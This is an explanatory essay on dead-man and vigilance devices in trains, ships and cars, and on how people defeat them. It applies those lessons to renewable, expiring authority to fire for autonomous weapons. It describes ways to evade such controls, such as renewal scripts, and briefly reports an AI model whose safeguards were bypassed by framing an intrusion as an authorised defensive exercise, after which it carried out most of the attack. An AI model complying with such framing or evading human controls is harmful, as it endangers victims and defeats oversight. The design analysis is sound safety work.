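CN's managers, the unions and the regulator all knew that engineers were defeating the pedal, but none of them stopped the practice. A senior CN executive testified that the company had lightened the pedal's spring and tried strict supervision. Neither measure worked. The lasting remedy was a vigilance device, known in Canada as a reset safety control, but CN had fitted it to only 459 of about 1,800 locomotives by 1985.

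The freight train's second locomotive had the newer device, but it was of no use there. Under an agreement with the engineers' union, CN put locomotives with more comfortable cabs at the front, regardless of which safety device they had. Foisy thought it far more likely that the train would have stopped if the lead locomotive had carried the newer device. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Uncontrolled movement, collision and derailment* (2018) records that Canada has required the device on all newly built locomotives since the inquiry.

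### Bypassed guards and weighted steering wheels

Factory workers also defeat safety devices, apparently more often than Canadian engineers did. A 2006 survey by HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, estimated that workers permanently or sometimes bypassed about 37 per cent of the protective devices on metalworking machines, such as the interlock that stops a machine when someone opens its guard. The estimate is based on reports from people in the industry, so it is less reliable than the Canadian inspectors' count.

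Workers usually bypass guards for practical reasons. They may need to see the cutting tool while setting up a job, or want to clear a jam without restarting the whole machine. They also do it to save time or because of false alarms. Some machines can't be adjusted properly with the guard closed, so the worker must either break the rule or leave the job undone.

Under ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks, machine designers must consider what would tempt a worker to defeat the device and remove the temptation where they can, for example by adding a slow, safe mode for setting up. They must also guard against defeat by hand or with readily available objects such as tape, coins and screws, a description that fits a red flag carried in every driver's cab.

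Some drivers have used weights to defeat the check that their hands are on the steering wheel. Early versions of Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, detected hands by the slight turning force they put on the wheel. In 2018, the US road safety regulator told the seller of the "Autopilot Buddy", a magnetic weight for the wheel, to stop selling it. In 2021, Consumer Reports testers hung a weighted chain on a Tesla's wheel and got the car to drive around a closed track with nobody in the driver's seat.

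Regulators have since begun to require checks on the driver's eyes as well. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, requires assistance systems of this kind to monitor where the driver is looking. Since July 2024, the European Union has required new car models to warn distracted drivers, and it set July 2026 as the date for extending the rule to all new cars. A weight can't imitate a gaze, so these checks rule out the easiest way to defeat the system. They still can't show that a driver who is looking at the road is paying attention to it.

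### Another machine: Hoxie, 2014

No one appears to have intended to defeat a safety device at Hoxie, Arkansas, where a southbound Union Pacific freight train collided head-on with a northbound one at 2:28 a.m. on 17 August 2014, killing both members of the southbound crew. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Report HQ-2014-10* describes how the southbound train passed a flashing yellow signal, a steady yellow and a red, and was still travelling at 45 miles an hour when it hit the other train.

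American trains must sound two long blasts, a short one and another long one at public road crossings. On many locomotives, the engineer can start an automatic horn sequencer, often with a foot pedal, that repeats the pattern until someone switches it off. Using the horn is one of the ordinary driving tasks that restart the alerter's timer. On a series of 40 Union Pacific locomotives, the factory had wired the timer to the sounding of the horn, so each automatic blast restarted the timer as if the engineer had acted.

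The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015) sets out the last five minutes:

- The engineer started the sequencer 4 minutes and 53 seconds before the collision.
- It ran for 4 minutes and 6 seconds. In that time, the engineer changed the throttle once but did nothing after passing the steady yellow signal.
- He switched the sequencer off after a road crossing, and the trains collided 44 seconds later. (The other two figures imply 47 seconds.)

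At that speed, the alerter waited 53 seconds before sounding, so it could not have gone off in the final stretch however the factory had wired it. In the four minutes before that, the agency identified two periods in which the alerter could have sounded and then, if nobody responded, stopped the train. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave railroads a higher count, saying that the crew would have received at least three warnings, according to the Associated Press' *Automatic horn may be behind fatal Arkansas train crash*.

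It is uncertain whether a warning would have prevented the collision. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains* concluded that both crew members had fallen asleep, the engineer partly because of inadequately treated sleep apnoea, and listed the sequencer as a contributing factor. The Federal Railroad Administration, using software that estimates fatigue from work history and sleep information, judged that fatigue was not probable for either of them. The NTSB's explanation is more convincing because it takes account of a medical condition that a work schedule would not reveal. But the engineer switched off the horn less than a minute before the impact, so he can't have been in deep, unbroken sleep. He might also have silenced an alarm by reflex, as the engineer at Red Oak seems to have done.

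The federal rule on alerters closes this loophole by allowing the horn to restart the timer only when the engineer moves its handle. If the engineer starts the sequencer, the first blast results from a human action, but the later ones don't and must not restart the timer. Only the engineer's direct action on certain controls or the reset button may do so. The rule has applied to new locomotives since June 2013 and, since January 2017, to older ones that lead trains at more than 25 miles an hour. The Hoxie locomotive was therefore still exempt at the time of the collision.

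Christopher Hart, then the NTSB's acting chairman, described the fault as treating "automated events as if they had been human inputs", as quoted in Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Meeting on 2014 Freight Trains' Collision* (2016). Union Pacific corrected its locomotives, and the regulator asked every freight railroad to look for horns or any other automatic systems that had the same effect. Herrmann's *Technical Bulletin MP&E 18-01*, effective August 2025, gives federal inspectors guidance on enforcing the requirement.

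Requiring a person to act directly prevents other machines from falsely resetting the timer, but a sleepy engineer can still reset it by reflex. The requirement also works only if someone traces every wire or line of software that can restart the timer. The Hoxie locomotives were more than 20 years old, and the fault attracted attention only after two people had died.

### A built-in exception: Bedlam Quarry, 2008

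Some devices switch themselves off in conditions their designers thought were safe. On 6 October 2008, a shunting locomotive at Bedlam Quarry in Britain was moving 16 loaded wagons down a slope at walking pace when its main brake handle stopped working. A pin five millimetres thick had broken inside it, so moving the handle no longer released air from the train's brake pipe. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Locomotive struck by runaway train from quarry* (2009) explains why the dead-man's pedal did not help.

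The driver sensibly tried the locomotive's own brake, but it acted on only four axles and could not hold a 1,700-tonne train. Applying that brake also disabled the pedal, so taking a foot off it did nothing. The designers had made the pedal switch off whenever the pressure in the locomotive's brake cylinders reached 30 pounds per square inch, so that a driver could leave the seat to watch the train or cross to the other side of the cab.

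If the driver had released the locomotive's brake, the pedal would have started working again and applied the brakes on the whole train. Few people on a runaway train would think to release the only brake that seemed to be working, and the quarry's training had not covered it. The crew jumped off. The train reached 41 kilometres an hour and hit the back of another locomotive more than 1.5 kilometres away, but nobody was seriously hurt.

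In making this exception, the designers took high brake pressure as a sign that the train was under control. That made sense for a train stopped or creeping along with its brakes on, but at Bedlam Quarry the pressure was high because the driver was losing control.

A Canadian accident eight years later involved a similar exception. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that a parked train at Estevan, Saskatchewan, began to roll after its engineer, reaching for a paper towel, knocked the main brake handle into the release position and left the cab. The locomotive's own brake was still on, which kept its vigilance device switched off. The device was supposed to switch on if the train reached 2.5 miles an hour, but the train rolled at less than one mile an hour for about a minute before striking a wagon on another train, causing minor damage.

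The manufacturer specified a wake-up speed of half a mile an hour. Canadian Pacific had found a higher setting in tests six months earlier and changed nothing. The national rules required the device to respond when "speed is detected" but did not specify a minimum. Checks after the collision found the higher setting on 200 of Canadian Pacific's 1,345 locomotives and 186 of CN's 1,906.

### The same defeats in a weapon

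All four kinds of defeat could occur with heartbeat authority. An enemy could also forge renewals or force someone to give them, a separate problem that railways hardly face.

An unconscious commander's body could keep a weapon active if the console accepted a continuing state as renewal, such as a switch held down, a seat sensor that detects an occupant, or an identity card left in its slot. The card would stay in place even if the commander were killed. Requiring a new action for each renewal avoids this problem, which is also why railways added vigilance devices to held pedals.

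The equivalent of the flagstick is a renewal script, a few lines of software that renew permission every nine minutes when it lasts for ten. A commander could also leave a key or password with a subordinate and an instruction to keep renewing. The subordinate might be attentive, but would lack the authority to decide and might not know what the weapon can detect. Anyone with the key could renew permission at the console, just as anyone can hold down a pedal. Soldiers could also have a much stronger motive than a train driver with a sore leg. If they fear that a lapse will leave their unit undefended, they may regard the script as the responsible choice. Superiors who want the weapon kept running may tolerate it, as CN's managers tolerated weights on the pedal.

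A script that automatically renews the authority to fire would be hard to detect from the timing of renewals alone. Perfectly regular intervals would be suspicious but not conclusive, because German train drivers also pressed the Sifa pedal at a steady rhythm. Anyone writing a script could easily vary the delay.

The commander's console could renew permission without anyone intending it if its software counted every message it sent, including automatic map updates and position reports, as activity by the commander. A function that clears every waiting prompt with one tap would be a milder version of this problem, since the commander would renew permissions without having looked at them. As with the horn sequencer, the remedy is to trace each renewal to a specific human action and reject any that software can produce by itself.

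A built-in exception might suspend the timer while the weapon is under attack, partway through an engagement or in a maintenance mode. There are serious reasons for the first exception, because a system defending a base against missiles could otherwise lose its permission to fire when an attack cuts its radio link. But an attack is also when the weapon is most likely to be firing, and when a commander who has lost contact may most need the permission to lapse. Anyone relying on the lapse would have to know exactly which conditions suspend the timer and how to end them, knowledge the crew at Bedlam Quarry lacked.

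## What do nuisance trips cost?

A nuisance trip is a warning, stop or lapse that occurs even though the operator is fit and willing to continue. Each one usually takes up two or three seconds of a train driver's time, and in tests drivers have answered hundreds in a row without letting the brakes apply. The greater harm builds up slowly, as people who have answered thousands of pointless prompts stop thinking about them or switch the device off. Ships' officers have switched theirs off often enough that accident investigators issued a warning. With a weapon controlled by radio, permission can also lapse because messages go missing, and a commander with a hundred weapons could face more than one false lapse a minute.

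### How often the alarm sounds

Most false warnings come from equipment that is working correctly. A driver with a clear line ahead may touch nothing for a minute. A device that senses only activity can't distinguish that driver from one who has collapsed, so it has to prompt both.

Rohter and Jacobius (1990), in *Test of Alerter/Emergency Braking System*, had 16 American engineers drive a simulated 63-mile freight run four times each, with the alerter working on about half of the runs. The alarm went off 14.7 times per run on average for rested engineers and 17.4 times for those who had already worked or driven a simulator for at least four hours. Runs took an hour and a half to two hours, so the alarm sounded roughly once every five to eight minutes. No engineer let it continue for 23 seconds, when the brakes would have been applied.

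The tired engineers received more alarms but took hardly any longer to answer them. Their longest alarms averaged 3.0 seconds, compared with 2.9 for the rested group. Four hours' work causes only mild tiredness, so this is weak evidence about a driver at three in the morning. The alerter also made no visible difference to how well the engineers drove. Their simulator scores averaged 79.8 per cent with it and 80.5 per cent without it.

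The engineers that Ozdemir and colleagues tested more than 30 years later received prompts at a similar rate. They pressed the alerter button about seven times an hour, not counting the alarms they cancelled by moving a control. Individual totals ranged from 16 to 49 presses. Across the two studies, engineers answered roughly 800 prompts, and none led to a penalty brake application.

In the earlier study, 11 of the 14 engineers who gave an opinion liked the alerter light. The only one who objected thought the device would be useless with an engineer who didn't care enough to stay awake, and a nuisance to one who did. This overlooks conscientious engineers who have a stroke, but it fits other engineers fairly well. The engineers in the study had used the device for only a few hours.

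### When the brakes come on for nothing

An unnecessary stop disrupts a train far more than an unnecessary prompt. On the alerter that Rohter and Jacobius tested, the penalty was a full service brake application, the strongest braking short of an emergency, and a loss of power. An engineer who advised Ozdemir and colleagues estimated that their simulated train needed two or three miles to reach operating speed, so even a brief stop delays a heavy freight train by minutes and may hold up the trains behind it.

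Braking that the driver did not choose also carries some risk. On a long freight train, heavy wagons at the rear can run up against those in front, and a skilled driver chooses where and how to brake to limit this. On a passenger vehicle, people may be standing. Transport for London (TfL) has studied the problem on buses, where automatic emergency braking sometimes activates when there is nothing to hit. According to TfL's *Bus Safety Standard bus braking data analysis*, ordinary braking already injures some passengers, mostly slightly, and false activations could injure more. In TfL's model, the system could still do more good than harm if false activations were rare enough, though the analysts saw possible weaknesses in the model. Trains brake more gently than buses, so the danger to passengers is probably smaller.

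Designers can reduce nuisance trips by making the device less demanding. *VCS*, by the manufacturer EKE-Electronics, describes a vigilance system that has adjustable intervals and stays off below a minimum speed, normally 10 kilometres an hour. A speed threshold makes sense because the German drivers said that most of their forced stops came during slow running and shunting. But it is also the kind of built-in exception that let the parked train at Estevan roll away.

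Railroads sometimes ask for more frequent prompts. The US rule of April 2012 required the alarm to come within 10 seconds of a set interval, calculated in seconds by dividing 2,400 by the speed in miles per hour. This works out to one prompt about every two-thirds of a mile. The Association of American Railroads asked for permission to prompt more often, arguing that this would be safer at low speeds. In its second *Locomotive Safety Standards* notice of 2012, the Federal Railroad Administration refused for speeds of 20 miles an hour and above. Below 20, where the formula could have allowed four minutes or more between prompts, the agency set the interval at 120 seconds.

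### One prompt in 4.8 million

Nearly every prompt reaches a driver who didn't need it, because drivers seldom collapse. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver collapses at the controls once in 10,000 eight-hour shifts, and that the device prompts once a minute, as it would under the US formula at 40 miles an hour if the driver touched no controls. Each shift then contains 480 prompts, so 10,000 shifts contain 4.8 million, one of which detects the collapse.

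On these figures, a driver who worked 220 shifts a year for 40 years would answer about 4.2 million prompts, of which slightly less than one, on average, would matter.

When using the controls restarts the timer, a larger share of prompts catches a collapse. Engineers in the simulators received about eight prompts an hour. At that rate, a shift contains 64 prompts, and one prompt in 640,000 catches a collapse, which is still far too rare for any driver to learn from experience that the prompt matters.

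A prompt can be worth having even if it provides almost no information. If drivers took one second to answer each of the 4.8 million prompts, they would spend about 1,300 hours on them for every collapse caught. That could be worthwhile to stop a runaway train.

The same arithmetic applies to stops. Suppose a fit driver misses the whole warning sequence only once in 100,000 prompts. In 4.8 million prompts, that makes 48 unnecessary stops for each real one. A count of penalty stops, such as the several dozen a year that Oman and Liu estimated for the United States, is therefore poor evidence of how many drivers the device has saved.

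The Federal Railroad Administration adopted an alerter requirement that it expected to cost nearly twice what it saved. Its *Locomotive Safety Standards* (2012) valued the accidents that the requirement would prevent over 20 years at about $2.3 million and put the costs at about $4.5 million, both discounted to present value. Most American freight locomotives already had alerters, so the estimated benefit covers only the gain from extending the requirement to the rest.

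### Crying wolf

People tend to ignore alarms when the false-alarm rate is high, especially when they are busy, according to a 1995 work by Getty and others that Ozdemir and colleagues cite. The engineers in Ozdemir and colleagues' own study also tended to miss more of the experimental tones as the driving became more demanding, but with only eight participants the trend was not statistically significant.

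Nuisance trips also reduce trust. In a report on a US field study of collision-avoidance systems in heavy trucks, Svenson found that fleet managers worried about false activations because the systems depend on drivers trusting and using them.

Drivers keep responding to an alerter because ignoring it stops the train, but they give the response less thought, as the Italian drivers did when they kept a finger on the button.

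Drivers who can't ignore a device can still disable it. A description of the new alerter in Rohter and Jacobius's report calls earlier alerters an "operational nuisance" that often demanded a reset in the middle of important work, and claims that this would "inevitably" lead crews to circumvent or disable them. The passage introduces a product meant to do better, so "inevitably" is probably too strong. The ATSB's long-haul crews and the simulator engineers put up with their alerters. The prediction has held up better at sea, where the devices are easier to switch off.

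### Ships with the alarm switched off

A ship's bridge watch alarm checks that the officer in charge is still active. The officer must reset it at an interval of 3 to 12 minutes. If the officer doesn't, a light comes on, and 15 seconds later an alarm sounds on the bridge. After another 15 seconds, an alarm sounds where the master or a backup officer is, and 90 seconds after that it reaches other members of the crew. The ship keeps going while the system summons someone else.

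The officer has to respond to the alarm only 5 to 20 times an hour, depending on the setting, but officers still switch it off. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) has completed 81 investigations of collisions, groundings and similar accidents since the alarm first became mandatory in June 2009. MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023) reports that 20 of them involved an officer keeping watch alone in darkness or poor visibility, a disabled alarm, or both. Crews saw the alarm as an "unnecessary nuisance", and many ships kept its key or code on the bridge, within reach of the officer the alarm was supposed to check.

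The cargo ship *Kairit* was nearly wrecked in October 2024. According to MSIU's *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (2025), from Malta's marine safety investigators, the chief officer sent the seaman on watch with him to make a routine safety check and then fell asleep in his chair. At 6:50 a.m. the master came to the bridge and found the ship 1.5 nautical miles off course and heading for the Danish coast. Alarms were ringing, the chief officer was still asleep, and the watch alarm was switched off.

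If those ringing alarms did not wake the chief officer, another one on the bridge might not have either. The watch alarm's advantage is that its second stage would have called the master, who instead arrived by luck.

Other ships were less fortunate:

- *Beaumont* ran aground in Spain in December 2012. According to The Nautical Institute's *6 On/6 Off watchkeeping = fatigue* (2013), it had steamed at 11.5 knots for more than an hour with nobody in control and the watch alarm off.
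- *Danio* hit the Farne Islands, off north-east England, after its chief officer had been asleep for more than three hours. YBW's *Cargo ship ran aground after fatigued watch officer fell asleep* reports that the alarm was permanently switched off.
- *NCL Salten* ran aground in Norway in May 2025. The second officer admitted falling asleep but said that no alarm had sounded, and an inspection supported him, as The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025) reports.

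With the interval set to 12 minutes, a working alarm would have called a second officer to *Beaumont*'s bridge about 12.5 minutes after the last reset. At 11.5 knots, the ship would have travelled 2.4 nautical miles in that time, which is a long way near a coast but much less than it actually covered.

When the *Lysblink Seaways* grounded in western Scotland, its watch alarm was off and its officer of the watch had drunk half a litre of rum. Seatrade Maritime's *Yo ho ho and half a bottle of rum* adds that a separate radar alarm had sounded every six minutes and that the officer had been able to reset it. He could do this by reflex even though he was plainly unfit to navigate.

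Annoyance does not explain every case. An officer who has been drinking may not want an alarm that summons colleagues. In other cases, nobody turned the alarm on. TAIIB, Latvia's transport accident investigators, examined a ship whose alarm should have started automatically with the autopilot but had to be switched on by hand. The international standard includes a manual "off" setting. Like the railway accident reports, the ship accident reports leave out voyages that ended safely.

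MAIB also criticised older add-on alarms that the officer must reset by pressing a button, when radar controls or movement sensors could reset them automatically. Automatic resets would remove most of the annoyance and much of the temptation to switch the alarm off. They would also be weaker evidence that the officer is alert, because shifting in a chair takes even less attention than pressing a button. A company order to use the alarm is cheaper but achieves less. The owners of *BBC Marmara*, which ran aground in Scotland in 2021 with its watch officer asleep, had posted such an order on the bridge. The Maritime Executive's *UK MAIB* (2023) reports that investigators of that accident found that disabling bridge alarms was endemic in the industry.

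### False lapses on a radio link

A commander's renewal travels by radio, while a train driver's button is wired to the brakes, so the radio link adds a source of nuisance trips that trains don't have. Suppose a weapon needs both human renewals and an automatic link heartbeat, and permission lapses if too many heartbeat messages in a row fail to arrive. A bad link can then stop the weapon even when the commander is alert and renews on time.

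If the console sends a message every *h* seconds, each message is lost independently with probability *p*, and permission lapses after *k* losses in a row, then:

false lapses per hour ≈ (3600 / *h*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)

The first term is the number of messages per hour. The second is the chance that *k* particular messages in a row all go missing. The third is the chance that the message before them arrived, which ensures that one long gap counts as one lapse rather than several.

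A console that sends a message every 5 seconds sends 720 an hour. If one message in ten is lost and three losses in a row end permission, the formula gives 720 × 0.001 × 0.9, or about 0.65 false lapses an hour. It is tolerable for one weapon to stop every hour and a half, but a hundred such weapons would produce 65 false lapses an hour, and somebody would have to deal with each of them.

Waiting for six losses in a row seems to solve the problem. The rate of false lapses falls a thousandfold, to about 0.065 an hour across all 100 weapons, or one every 15 hours. But the weapon then takes up to 30 seconds to detect a real loss of contact, instead of 15, and during the extra 15 seconds it may keep firing with nobody able to stop it.

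### Why real losses break the formula

That trade-off holds only if messages are lost independently, and radio messages are not. A vehicle that drives behind a hill or a building loses every message until it comes out the other side. Interference lasts as long as its source does, and an enemy who jams the link will block many messages in a row.

A small change to the formula allows for this. Keep the average loss at one message in ten, but suppose that once a message has been lost, the next one is lost with probability *q*. Then:

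false lapses per hour ≈ (3600 / *h*) × *p* × (1 − *q*) × *q*^(*k* − 1)

If *q* equals *p*, this reduces to the original formula. If *q* is 0.8, an average gap lasts five messages, or about 25 seconds. The value of 0.8 is also only an illustration, but a 25-second gap is hardly extreme for a vehicle moving among buildings.

| Losses in a row before a lapse | Time to notice a real loss | False lapses an hour, 100 weapons, independent losses | False lapses an hour, 100 weapons, losses in bursts |
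|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 seconds | 65 | 922 |
| 4 | 20 seconds | 6.5 | 737 |
| 5 | 25 seconds | 0.65 | 590 |
| 6 | 30 seconds | 0.065 | 472 |

When losses come in bursts, doubling the wait from 15 seconds to 30 only halves the number of false lapses. To reach the 0.065 an hour given by the simple formula, the weapon would have to tolerate 46 losses in a row and so carry on for nearly four minutes after losing contact. An engineer who measured only the average loss would miss this, because the average is the same in both columns. The engineer needs to measure how long the gaps last, using the actual radios on the actual ground.

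Bursts can also affect many weapons at once. If all 100 receive their messages through one relay and it fails for a minute, all 100 permissions lapse almost simultaneously. The hourly average might look acceptable, but the commander would have 100 weapons holding fire at once and 100 permissions to restore. Someone in a hurry to restore them would be strongly tempted to use a single "renew all" button.

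## How would renewable authority to fire work in a weapon?

The commander would send the weapon a signed message permitting it to attack certain targets in a certain area until a stated time. Before every engagement, a part of the weapon separate from its targeting software would check the message against a clock. If the time had passed and no newer message had arrived, the weapon would hold fire. The components are ordinary, and in 1989 computer scientists described permissions that expire on their own. But the main American rules and proposals include at most an expiry or a check before each action. None requires a person to renew permission at set intervals.

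### The permission message

At 14:00, the commander of the armed vehicle guarding the bridge sends it a permission that contains:

- the identity of the vehicle
- the class of target, such as armoured vehicles
- the area, such as the bridge and 300 metres of road on either side
- the start, 14:00, and the expiry, 14:10
- a serial number, say 41
- the default on lapse, which is to hold fire.

The commander's console then adds a digital signature, a number that it calculates from the message and a secret key. The vehicle holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but not create one. If anyone changes the area or the expiry, the signature no longer matches the message. A valid signature proves that someone used the commander's key, but that person may not be the commander.

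Before each engagement, the vehicle checks four things:

1. The signature is valid and the message names this vehicle.
2. No message with a higher serial number has arrived.
3. The time on its clock falls between the start and the expiry.
4. The target belongs to the permitted class and is inside the permitted area.

If any check fails, the weapon holds fire. The serial number stops an enemy from reusing a recorded message. Suppose message 41 authorized fire across the whole town and message 42 limited it to the bridge. Without serial numbers, anyone who replayed message 41 before it expired could restore the authority to fire across the whole town.

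The renewal at 14:08 is a complete new message, number 42, that expires at 14:18. Sending a full replacement lets the commander narrow the area or drop a class of target while renewing. A message that only added ten minutes would extend terms the commander may no longer have in mind. Renewals don't accumulate, so six taps at 14:08 still give an expiry of 14:18. The vehicle should also reject any expiry more than ten minutes away, because otherwise a tired commander could send one permission that lasted all week.

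The designer has to decide what expiry means for a shot already in the air. If permission expires at 14:18, a shell fired at 14:17:50 with a flight time of 20 seconds lands 10 seconds after the permission has lapsed. Treating the expiry as the latest time of impact is safer for anyone planning to cross the bridge at 14:18, but the vehicle must then add the flight time to the current time before it fires. A loitering munition is a small armed aircraft that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. It could check its permission again during the dive for as long as it can still turn away.

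Burak Oktenli, who researches how to control what autonomous systems may do, suggests in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy that a weapon could lose permission to engage but still navigate, track a target, relay data or return to a set area. If the vehicle keeps sending pictures of the bridge, the commander can use them to decide whether to renew permission.

### Why no message has to arrive

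Permissions that expire on their own are well established in computing. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposes them for workstations that keep local copies of files from a central server. Local copies save time, but a workstation may still be using its copy after somebody has changed the original. Under a lease, the server will not change the file without the workstation's approval for a short period, say ten seconds. The workstation can use its copy freely during that period, after which it has to check with the server again.

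If someone wants to change the file but the workstation has crashed or the network has failed, the server waits for the lease to run out. It doesn't need to contact the workstation, because both computers use their clocks to determine when the right has ended. Similarly, a commander who can't reach the vehicle can stop renewing its authority to fire and wait for it to expire.

Gray and Cheriton compared leases with two alternatives. A workstation could check with the server before every use of a file, which is like asking a human to approve every shot. Or it could keep its copy indefinitely and rely on the server to announce any change, which is like relying on a stop command. The Andrew file system had tried both. Its later version used announcements, and a workstation that missed one could keep using an outdated file until its next routine check, up to ten minutes later.

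On the file traffic that the researchers measured, a ten-second lease cut the checking messages to a tenth of what constant checking required. The server's total load was within 5 per cent of its load with leases that never expired, so a short permission was nearly as efficient as a permanent one. Short leases worked this well because workstations read files often, changed them rarely and renewed leases with almost no effort. Renewing a weapon's authority to fire would take a commander's attention, a much greater burden that the model leaves out.

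One of their refinements would suit a commander with many weapons. The server could regularly broadcast a single extension covering all the files that many workstations shared. To change one file, the server left it out of the next broadcast and waited for its current permission to expire. A commander could likewise withdraw one vehicle's permission by omitting it from the next renewal.

### When the clocks disagree

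Waiting for a lapse is safe only if the two clocks agree. Suppose the permission expires at 14:18, and the commander plans to send an ambulance across the bridge at that moment. A clock that is wrong by one minute can have four effects:

| Error | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle's clock is slow | It may keep firing until 14:19 | Danger |
| Commander's clock is fast | The ambulance leaves at 14:17 | Danger |
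| Vehicle's clock is fast | It stops firing at 14:17 | Nuisance trip |
| Commander's clock is slow | The ambulance leaves at 14:19 | Delay |

Gray and Cheriton found the same pattern. A slow clock at the holder or a fast one at the server could cause errors in the data, while the opposite faults only produced extra messages.

Their remedy was to allow for a margin. The time for which the holder can use a lease is:

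usable time = max(0, term granted − delivery time − clock allowance)

If a permission takes 3 seconds to arrive and the clocks may differ by 2 seconds, the vehicle can use a ten-minute permission for 9 minutes and 55 seconds, while a five-second permission would leave it no usable time.

Ordinary clock drift hardly matters over such short periods. A clock that loses two seconds a day loses about a seventieth of a second in ten minutes. The greater risks are a clock that resets after a power cut and one that takes its time from satellite signals, which an enemy can imitate. Gray and Cheriton excluded clock failures from their guarantee and considered them much rarer than crashes or lost messages. That was reasonable for an office network, but an enemy might cause such failures on purpose. The vehicle should measure time with an internal clock that cannot run backwards, and treat its authority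 to fire as lapsed if it can't verify the time.

### Why the targeting software should not check its own permission

The simplest design would have the software that finds and selects targets also check the permission, but any fault or deception affecting the software could then affect the check. Oktenli makes this argument in an earlier article for the Modern War Institute, using a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. The attackers got past an AI model's safeguards by presenting the task as an authorised defensive exercise, and the model carried out most of the work of breaking into about thirty organisations.

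Oktenli proposes enforcing permission at the point of action, outside the AI system and preferably with hardware that the system cannot control. In the armed vehicle, this could be a small separate computer on the firing circuit, with its own clock and the commander's public key. The circuit would stay open unless that computer closed it. The targeting software could request any number of shots, but it could not extend its own permission. New York's dead-man's button was similarly independent, because releasing it directly opened a switch and an air valve.

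Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose a similar design for a different reason. They worry that a company supplying an AI model could change what a military system does by updating the model or restricting its use. They would therefore let suppliers' models analyse and recommend, but keep authorisation in a separate layer that the state owns, so that a new version of the model could not alter the rules for firing. Neither Wei and Shu nor Oktenli tested a working system, so the case for separation remains theoretical.

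A separate computer can check the permission's signature, serial number and time limit without help. It can also check the vehicle's position if it has its own navigation equipment. But it normally has to rely on the targeting software to classify the target. If that software mistakes an ambulance for an armoured vehicle, the separate computer receives the wrong classification and allows the shot. An expiry is still worth having because it would limit how long such a mistake could continue, but it would not prevent the first shot.

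Oktenli also warns that steps that are each acceptable can add up to serious harm. A permission that covers one shot at an armoured vehicle also covers the next 20, even if the commander expected two or three. Adding a maximum number of engagements to the message would help, because the weapon would then have to stop firing when it reached that limit or the permission expired, whichever came first.

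### A working link with nobody deciding

A link heartbeat and a human renewal need separate timers. Suppose the console sends an automatic heartbeat every five seconds, the vehicle treats the link as lost after 15 seconds of silence, and the commander must renew every ten minutes. The vehicle can then be in four states:

| Link | Human permission | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|
| Working | In force | May fire |
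| Working | Lapsed | Holds fire, while the console prompts the commander |
| Lost | In force | Depends on the design |
| Lost | Lapsed | Holds fire |

A link heartbeat alone can't produce the result in the second row. If a shell kills the commander at 14:09 but leaves the console running, the heartbeats continue all afternoon. A vehicle with both timers still stops at 14:18, because only a human action can restart the longer one. Leases alone don't provide this protection. Gray and Cheriton noted that even an idle workstation could keep requesting extensions. That is harmless for files, but a script that did the same for a weapon would renew its authority to fire without any human action.

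The third row involves a choice about what happens when the link is lost. If permission ends immediately, the commander never has to wait ten minutes to stop a vehicle that is out of contact, but jamming can disarm it in 15 seconds. If the vehicle may continue until its permission expires, it can fight through short interruptions, but nobody can correct it while the link is down.

### The locomotive and the beltpack

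The nearest railway relative of this arrangement is a locomotive that someone drives by radio from the ground. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R95W0291* describes the equipment that Canadian National was using at Symington Yard, Winnipeg, in 1995. The operator wore a control unit called a beltpack, and any of three conditions would stop the train:

- The operator left the controls alone for 60 seconds and didn't respond to an alarm. Pressing a reset button or changing a control restarted the timer.
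- The beltpack tilted more than 45 degrees for over a second and stayed tilted through a three-second alarm, which suggested that the operator had fallen. Operators could extend this limit to 60 seconds while they worked between wagons.
- The radio link failed.

The railway therefore ran a link check and a human check side by side, much like the vehicle's two timers. An accident on 5 November 1995 showed how an operator could satisfy both checks without knowing what the train was doing.

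Just before 2:30 a.m., the radio link to a train of 85 wagons failed and the emergency brakes came on at about 10 miles an hour. The strain broke an already cracked part on the eleventh wagon, and the train separated. The break was about a mile from the operator, and a road bridge restricted his view. An automatic voice message told him that communications had failed and that he could recover control from the beltpack. He recovered control, and the next status message did not indicate that the train had separated.

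He then ordered the train forward. The locomotives hit the wagons they had left behind, derailed some of them and pushed them into a pile over the next 22 minutes. A second radio-controlled train on the adjacent track hit the wreckage. Nobody was hurt, although the first of six tank cars loaded with liquefied petroleum gas was touching the pile.

Every speed command the operator sent restarted the 60-second timer. He was awake, upright and trying hard to control the train, and the radio worked for most of that time, but he could not see the wagons. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada concluded that the system had not given the operators enough safeguards and technology.

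Earlier nuisance trips also seem to have influenced how the operators responded. Communications with trains in the yard had failed eight times in the previous two weeks, and employees had learned from the resulting inspections to suspect the radio equipment rather than the wagons. A company notice required an inspection after any such stop if the operator had selected a speed of four miles an hour or more. The first operator had selected 15 but seems to have continued without an inspection. The second operator did ask for an inspection, but the tower reported nothing unusual, and he tried several times to move his derailed train.

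A commander who restores a vehicle's permission after a radio failure could be in the same position. The console could show a working link and a valid permission but not who has walked onto the bridge. Deciding what the commander should have to check before restoring permission is a separate problem. The accident also shows that the default action when permission lapses can itself cause damage, since the emergency braking broke the train in two.

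### Permissions within permissions

In a larger force, several people would share the authority that the lone commander has held so far. Suppose a government permits the defence of a border district against armoured vehicles until midnight on Friday. Within that permission, a brigade commander allows the defence of the bridge until 20:00 today. An operator at the console then renews the vehicle's permission to fire for ten minutes at a time.

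The vehicle may fire only while all three permissions are in force, so its authority ends at the earliest of the three expiries:

time of lapse = min(government's expiry, commander's expiry, operator's expiry)

If the operator's renewal at 19:55 would last until 20:05 but the brigade commander's expires at 20:00, the vehicle must stop at 20:00 unless the commander renews too. Similarly, the operator can narrow the areas and targets the commander has allowed but can't widen them. To enforce these limits, the government signs a message that names the commander's key, and the commander signs one that names the operator's. The vehicle needs to store only the government's public key to check the whole chain.

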